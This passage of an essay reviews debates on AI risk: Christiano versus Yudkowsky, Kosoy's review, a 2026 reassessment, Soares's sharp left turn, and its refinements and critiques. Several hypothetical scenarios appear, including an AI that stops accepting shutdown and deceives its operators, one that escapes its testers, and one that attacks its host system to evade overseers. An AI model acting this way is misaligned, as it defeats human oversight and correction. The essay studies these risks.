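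The review also credits Christiano with making people's beliefs more transparent, and an exchange in the comments suggests why that mattered. One commenter had privately listed their disagreements with *AGI Ruin* and found that many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept the list private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Another commenter told him he was part of the cause, because people stop proposing things when a community's leader writes angrily that everyone else's efforts are useless. Others had kept quiet for different reasons, such as feeling that they were still learning and had little to add.

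### Kosoy's critical review

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher long associated with MIRI, reviewed Christiano's post at length in December 2023. She divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets", names she hoped were too ridiculous to start a feud. Prosers are named after prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with current machine-learning methods without first finding a new theory of intelligence. They tend to be more optimistic, expect a slow takeoff and prefer to reproduce problems in the laboratory. Poets tend to be more pessimistic, expect a fast takeoff and want to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy put Christiano among the Prosers and Yudkowsky among the Poets, and said she could count as a Poet herself.

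She traced Christiano's disagreements to three sources: the speed of takeoff, his attitude to prosaic alignment, and a dispute about how people should argue. This grouping is useful because his 27 points are far from independent, and someone who changes their mind about takeoff should probably change it about several other points. In a slow takeoff, researchers have time to learn from systems similar to the dangerous ones. In a fast one, a single developer may have the only transformative AI, and what that AI does will settle the future, so the idea of a pivotal act makes more sense.

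Kosoy thinks fairly fast takeoff is plausible. She believes human minds have several important properties that current AI lacks, and that progress will come in spurts as researchers discover how to reproduce them in AI. For the same reason, she expects transformative AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does.

#### A smooth curve with a sudden bend

Her argument about self-improvement starts from a model that Christiano had used before. If *x* is the level of AI ability and it grows at a rate equal to its own square, then

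*x*′ = *x*², which gives *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*).

Growth is smooth but goes to infinity at time *T*. Christiano had also argued that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, so overall progress doesn't jump suddenly when the new one overtakes it. Kosoy combines these ideas using two curves. One represents AI that helps with research in ordinary ways, such as by providing better tools, and the other represents AI designed specifically to improve itself. Actual progress follows whichever curve is higher.

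She gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose growth on the first curve would run to infinity at *t* = 10. The second design grows three times as fast at any given level of ability (*x*′ = 3*x*²) and catches up at *t* = 5.

| Time | Ordinary AI assistance | AI designed for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
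| about 6.7 | 0.30 | infinite |

At *t* = 5, the time remaining drops from 5 units to 5/3, or about 1.7. Ability does not jump then, and anyone tracking only the leading curve would have kept predicting *t* = 10. The model shows that a long stretch of smooth progress can end abruptly, but not that the steeper curve exists. Kosoy bases her case for the steeper curve on her own theoretical work, which suggests that strong self-improvement could arrive early compared with other abilities. Christiano sees nothing special about self-improvement.

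A commenter thought the debate mixed up how fast AI would improve before AGI with how fast it would improve afterward. They expected gradual progress until AGI, because hardware and investment change slowly. But they thought an AGI able to do research by itself might reach superintelligence within months, since it would work much faster than people. If so, Christiano could be wrong about the year after AGI even if he was right about progress until then.

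#### Doubts about prosaic methods

Kosoy's second group of objections is about whether the methods Christiano favours would work. He hopes to divide large tasks into small steps that people can check separately. She thinks this suits formal proofs, where people can check each line in isolation, but not most reasoning. Following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking about the subject, which people can't do from a fragment. An AI might also get around its human overseers by attacking the computer system it runs on.

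She also has doubts about training AI to imitate people. A model that learns by predicting text has to match a writer's phrasing and spelling as well as the facts, even if the user cares only about the facts, so imitation is an inefficient way to build a capable system. Developers can add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on how well it does at tasks, but then the model is no longer simply imitating people and loses the safety that imitation was supposed to provide.

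She also doesn't assume that AI will help alignment research as much as it helps AI research in general. Developers may find it much easier to define success in AI research than in alignment research, and so to produce training data for it. In response to Christiano's breeding analogy, she points out that friendly humans already exist for breeders to select, whereas nobody has yet seen an aligned superhuman AI.

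#### Concessions and the "missing mood"

Kosoy largely sides with Christiano on how to argue. She calls the Higgs prediction incredibly biased and agrees that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims on vague grounds. She also accepts that MIRI's failures are weak evidence of how hard alignment is, that checking is easier than generating, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to think nobody else could have written his list.

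But she thinks Christiano missed an argument that Yudkowsky makes elsewhere about rockets. Overlooking something important in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it unusually efficient. She argues that uncertainty about AI should likewise make people more worried, because a good future is a narrow target. Christiano would probably dispute how narrow it is, since he says hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, with several separate ways for things to turn out well.

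Her last complaint is about a "missing mood" among prosers, who in her view debate which plan is best without saying often enough that the world's present course is nowhere near sane. She imagines a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to use a theory nobody understands to direct the blast away from Earth. She concludes that people should stop advancing AI capabilities and think. The complaint is a little unfair to Christiano, whose agreements include the world's likely failure to respond well, but his post does not call for a halt.

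### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky replied under Kosoy's review that he was no Poet. He did not believe anyone could solve the problem on paper, or by adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping their good behaviour would carry over to dangerous ones. His message to humanity was to "back off and augment", that is, to stop, increase human intelligence and only then try again. Kosoy amended her text to call him a "sort-of Poet".

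Yudkowsky's answer changes the dispute, which Kosoy had presented largely as one between theory and experiment. He thinks people as they are now will fail at both. When Kosoy asked how augmented humans would succeed, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that don't. He said he had guesses but would not share them, because any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further. One reader found this coy. Another thought it would harm the kind of theoretical research MIRI had tried to start, since many physicists who could never have invented quantum mechanics did useful work once others had explained the basics.

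### The list four years on

In spring 2026 a LessWrong user called lc, who is not an alignment researcher, compared the points in *AGI Ruin* with Christiano's reply and with what had happened since. Unlike the reviewers of *AGI Ruin*, lc graded individual claims. They still agreed with most of the list, but concluded that four years of AI progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's.

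One of the harshest verdicts was on point 8, where Yudkowsky says that methods for solving problems we want AI to solve readily carry over to ones we don't, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. According to lc, this had turned out to be wrong in the way that mattered, because AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and a model improved much faster at those than at everything else. Companies could therefore train models for safety work, such as catching other models that cheat on their tasks.

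Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that companies were training hardest for software engineering, the skill that speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. He also argued that a company can push one skill only a little ahead of the others before it needs broader training to progress further. Another commenter leaned towards lc's view, because the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had seemed to carry over so little to other tasks. The companies could probably settle much of this with their own measurements, but nobody in the discussion had them.

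Point 12 says that operating at a high level of intelligence is a drastic change from operating at a lower one. lc thought the size of each step mattered more. On this view, the methods used to align GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get safely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then on to the next model. A commenter answered that equal steps in ability need not bring equal steps in danger. Several harmless models in a row could pass every test, and then a slightly more capable one could deceive its testers and escape.

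lc also disputed point 30, Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check a powerful AI's plans. lc wrote that AI systems were already much better than lc at finding security flaws in software, yet did almost nothing that lc couldn't have understood with an explanation. But those systems were trying to help, while Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that wants to mislead the person checking its work. In a reply, one user estimated that people might need months or years to understand a design for GPU-destroying nanotechnology well enough to be sure it had no other targets.

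Not every verdict favoured Christiano. On point 13, about deception, lc thought Christiano had overlooked a sentence where Yudkowsky had already addressed his objection. When a commenter challenged the verdict on point 19, which says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world instead of its own sensory data, lc admitted attacking a straw man.

The broader complaint was that *AGI Ruin* relies too heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", so that no existing model can ever count against it. Yudkowsky has often replied to such criticism that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc answered that some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the landing had predicted the path rather well.

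One commenter said this was basically just Christiano, and that even his lead was not huge. Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had recently told the commenter that he now put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 per cent. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another commenter objected that several people, including the commenter, had shared the views in Christiano's post.

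Christiano deserves credit for foreseeing that developers would train AI on many short tasks and then combine those skills in larger projects alongside people. But the central claims of *AGI Ruin* are about AI that could defeat humanity, and no such system existed when lc was writing. Christiano would expect a series of models that cause no catastrophe, but such a series is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, whose main analogy is with evolution, where humans stopped being aligned with reproductive fitness only at the end.

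## Soares's post on the sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* devotes one numbered point to the claim that an AI's abilities generalise further than its alignment. Ten days later, Soares devoted a whole post to the claim, *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*. Rob Bensinger helped him write it and posted it while Soares was travelling. Soares said he wasn't terribly happy with the post but thought it was better than nothing.

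Soares complains in the post that people misread his pessimism. He thinks that alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems humanity has solved, but that people will probably have to master a general intelligence before they have had much time to work with one. He is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the central difficulty.

### Why abilities should spread and alignment should not

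Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that works well so far outside its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. That AI could threaten the world more or less on its own. Nobody would have to train it for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting them for rocket engineering.

Soares explains this by arguing that good thinking forms an "attractor well", like a hollow that a ball rolls into from many directions. Very different training tasks all reward accurate beliefs and effective planning, and a simple logic underlies both, so training on enough hard tasks pushes a system towards the same general skills. But those skills can serve almost any goal, and he sees no similar well that would draw the system towards the goal its makers prefer.

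He also expects the slide into the well to break whatever alignment the system already has. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks a trained willingness to be shut down conflicts with the rest of a capable AI's reasoning. He compares such habits to mistakes in arithmetic that people stop making once they understand it properly.

Soares's main example is human evolution, as it was Yudkowsky's. Apes could not have eaten for the sake of passing on their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but they still eat because they are hungry or enjoy the food. Soares takes this to show that a creature can come to understand the goal it was selected for without adopting it. An AI might likewise work out exactly what its makers wanted and still want something else.

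The comparison with evolution is a good answer to anyone who expects a smarter AI to behave better simply because it will understand people better. It is weaker evidence about what careful training can do, because developers, unlike evolution, can foresee the problem. Soares concedes that this foresight gives humans a better chance than natural selection had, but he leaves the case against particular training methods for another post.

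Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. Its systems pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids wishful thinking in the new situations, because that makes it more effective, but it is no longer willing to be shut down and starts deceiving its operators when that is useful.

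Soares argues that the turn doesn't require an AI to rewrite its own code, since humans left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their brains. He also rejects the idea that rivals with slightly weaker AIs would keep the first dangerous one in check, because humans abruptly surpassed other animals in such things as airspeed and cargo capacity. He reports several replies to this, including that culture gave humans their advantage and that nothing could now give a similar advantage over a world that already has culture. He doesn't answer them, saying only that disbelieving in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. This will not persuade anyone who shares Christiano's expectation of a gradual takeoff.

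### What the reviewer thought readers had missed

The post's only review, *Sharp Left Turn*, argues that the problem is more important and more specific than most people in the field realise. The reviewer had spent much of 2023 meeting people in the field who had read the post and taken away only that abilities generalise further than alignment. The reviewer wanted people to understand what would cause that outcome. The *Sharp Left Turn* glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's technical sister site, still defines the idea roughly by its outcome.

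The explanation starts with a neural network that learns by trial and error. Early on, it may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together more or less pursue some goal. Training repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction most improves its score, and a network that plans coherently towards a goal will usually score better, so training favours a coherent planner. But the planner stores its goal differently from the rules of thumb, and nothing in the adjustment copies the old goal across. If the planner scores better, training will favour it even if it has a different goal.

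The reviewer describes two ways this could happen. The network might switch fairly suddenly from the loose collection to a coherent planner. Or one part might be slightly better than the others at planning or at understanding its own situation, gain influence with each adjustment, and gradually remake the whole system around its own goal.

This account is more specific than Soares's image of a well, and it depends on a planner with the wrong goal still getting good scores. That could happen if its goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in training, or if it understands training well enough to behave in the way that gets rewarded, which Christiano agrees a capable AI would have reason to do. The review includes no experiment, and the reviewer admits that they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well. They also accept that readers may have missed the mechanism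 because the post explains it badly, but still call the post one of the most important on LessWrong in 2022.

### "On how various plans miss the hard bits"

In his July post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) went through other people's research plans and asked whether each would still work after a sharp left turn. The post finished 29 places above the one it builds on. It may have been more useful to voters because it applied the idea to work they knew.

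Most of the post consists of short dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of other researchers. One imaginary researcher proposes training AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how anyone would keep the AI truthful after the turn. He says that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamond, though diamond is a far simpler idea than truth.

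Another dialogue is about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano's centre was working on. The plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, and then train away any bad intentions it reveals. Soares replies that the first system may gain its new abilities outside training, as humans gained most of theirs through culture rather than genes. It may also start to think in concepts the second system can't read. He imagines scientists who scan animal brains throughout evolution and come to understand vision quite well, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics.

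That reply differs from the reviewer's account, in which training itself installs the new goal. In the dialogue, the AI gets much of its ability from its own learning, and training has little chance to correct it. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different precautions, and a reader could understandably come away unsure what the sharp left turn is.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits*, Soares lists at least nine approaches that he thinks assume away the problem or try to get around it. He sees about three lines of work supported by MIRI as attacking part of it, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. One is John Wentworth's research on "natural abstractions", the idea that very different minds will tend to form the same concepts because the world favours them. Soares doubts that any of these will succeed in time, and says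 he tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

One review praised the post for seriously engaging with other people's research, which the reviewer thought was rare in the field. Going further than Soares, the reviewer suspected that alignment had made very little progress in recent years, and that researchers had become a class of experts whose salaries and standing depended on believing their work was good and tractable. The reviewer also thought technical alignment research might not be particularly valuable. Soares, by contrast, thinks the problem can be solved and wants more people to work on it.

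The other review criticised Soares for arguing with imagined paraphrases of researchers' views instead of quoting their published work. The reviewer said they would have been embarrassed to publish such a post, but preferred it to no post. Someone replied that checking every section would have made such a broad survey impractical, and asked whether anybody had felt misrepresented.

Several people corrected Soares's descriptions of alignment plans. A contributor to the truthfulness proposal wrote that they had never considered it a plan for solving the central problems of alignment. Wentworth said he did not spend most of his time on the work that Soares's imagined version of him described, and another commenter corrected the account of eliciting latent knowledge. Soares had warned readers that his versions might be wrong, and had used real quotations from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman,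 two researchers who asked him to. The corrections don't necessarily undermine his main complaint, because a plan can differ from his paraphrase and still have no answer to the sharp left turn.

Christiano apparently wrote the most substantial reply, since its author speaks for Christiano's research centre and another commenter calls him Paul. He listed ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as by searching for better strategies internally or working out how to think better. He thought some of these were real problems but didn't think any of them made a fundamental difference. He argued that if developers had kept an AI aligned so far, the AI itself would try to stay aligned as it improved. Soares would deny that it had ever been aligned in a way that could survive the improvement.

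Christiano also said that he did not yet see the sharp left turn as a recurring bottleneck. He would have been more convinced if researchers had examined many plausible plans, watched them fail and traced the failures to a common cause. He thought existing plans failed for more basic reasons. This is a strong objection to Soares's count, which shows that many plans don't address the sharp left turn but not that any failed because of it.

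### The DeepMind version

In August, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divided the idea into numbered claims. Krakovna still endorsed this breakdown when she reviewed the post for the 2022 Review, and she compared it with what she called the "consensus" account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Claim | What it says | In the consensus account? |
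|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abilities generalise to many domains | Yes |
| 1a (optional) | They generalise in all those domains at the same time | No |
| 1b (optional) | They do so in a sudden jump | No |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the change | Only in a weaker form |
| 3 | Humans can't prevent the change or align the AI during it | Yes |

The DeepMind researchers suggested several ways that steady progress could lead to a sudden jump. An AI might improve at many skills while the lack of another holds it back. If it then understands that it is an AI in training, and how its makers test and use it, it can use all its other skills better at once. An AI with lasting memory might also learn more and more between training sessions until methods that had worked earlier stopped working.

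Most of the disagreement is about Claim 2. Krakovna thought the consensus account probably needs some version of it, because an AI can deceive its makers only if their methods for detecting deception fail. But she expected that most such failures would not mean the methods were fundamentally unsuited to more powerful systems. She thought researchers could improve their existing techniques, whereas the full claim says they need a different kind. Krakovna and colleagues made it much easier to say which part of Soares's argument one rejects, and the post deserved to rank higher than 157th.

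### Is evolution the right comparison?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) disputed the comparison. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when a generation dies, and evolution only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Humans avoided this loss by passing on knowledge through culture, so their abilities grew rapidly. Pope argued that AI developers should not expect a similar jump, because language models already learn from what people have written.

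In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thought Pope had left out half of what culture does. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes used "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI can learn in this open-ended way by itself, in any subject. He thought the change would probably take longer than a single training run.

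He replaces evolution with Ev, an imagined minor goddess who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to pass on their genes, so she gave them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a liking for exploration, and tested them in prehistoric Africa. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraceptives and people exploring video games on the sofa. Her design hasn't changed, but humans have created situations she never tested.

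The story resembles AI development more closely than evolution does, because Ev chooses the rewards and lets the creature learn, as a programmer would. Byrnes connects such changes with Yudkowsky's argument that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. This would explain why abilities survive the changes when alignment does not.

Some researchers argue that alignment should generalise further than ability, because people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to problems nobody had yet solved. Byrnes accepts this if the AI is robustly motivated to follow those preferences and people supervise it closely. He leans towards pessimism about an AI that keeps changing how it understands the world while working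 mostly alone.

A commenter was more hopeful, because developers give AI far more detailed guidance than Ev gave humans and can correct each model before building a slightly better one. Byrnes replied that models from before the turn cannot show what will happen after it. He believed that publicly available models in early 2025 still lacked open-ended learning. He noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, though he joked that this might already be out of date. AI has since settled several famous conjectures, which weakens his evidence. But software can check a formal proof, and Byrnes was most concerned with subjects such as strategy and philosophy, where no such checker exists.

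### What present models can show

Soares expected AIs to do increasingly well on tests of alignment before the turn, and thought this would give people a false sense of security. He wrote in 2022 that he would learn little from a language model's skill at moral questions. He compared this to chimpanzees, which follow human cues better than squirrels do but, if made much smarter, would be no more likely to give up their hunger for the sake of their genes.

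By the same reasoning, bad behaviour in present models doesn't confirm Soares's theory. One commenter on lc's *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* wrote that leading models tend to aim for apparent success, and took this as evidence against the idea that training makes them care about the real world and not just proxies for it. But a model that already pursues a proxy has a different problem from the one Soares describes, in which good behaviour breaks down as a model becomes far more capable.

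Soares admitted that this makes his claim inconvenient to test, since he thought people had already seen most of the advance evidence they were going to get. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels.
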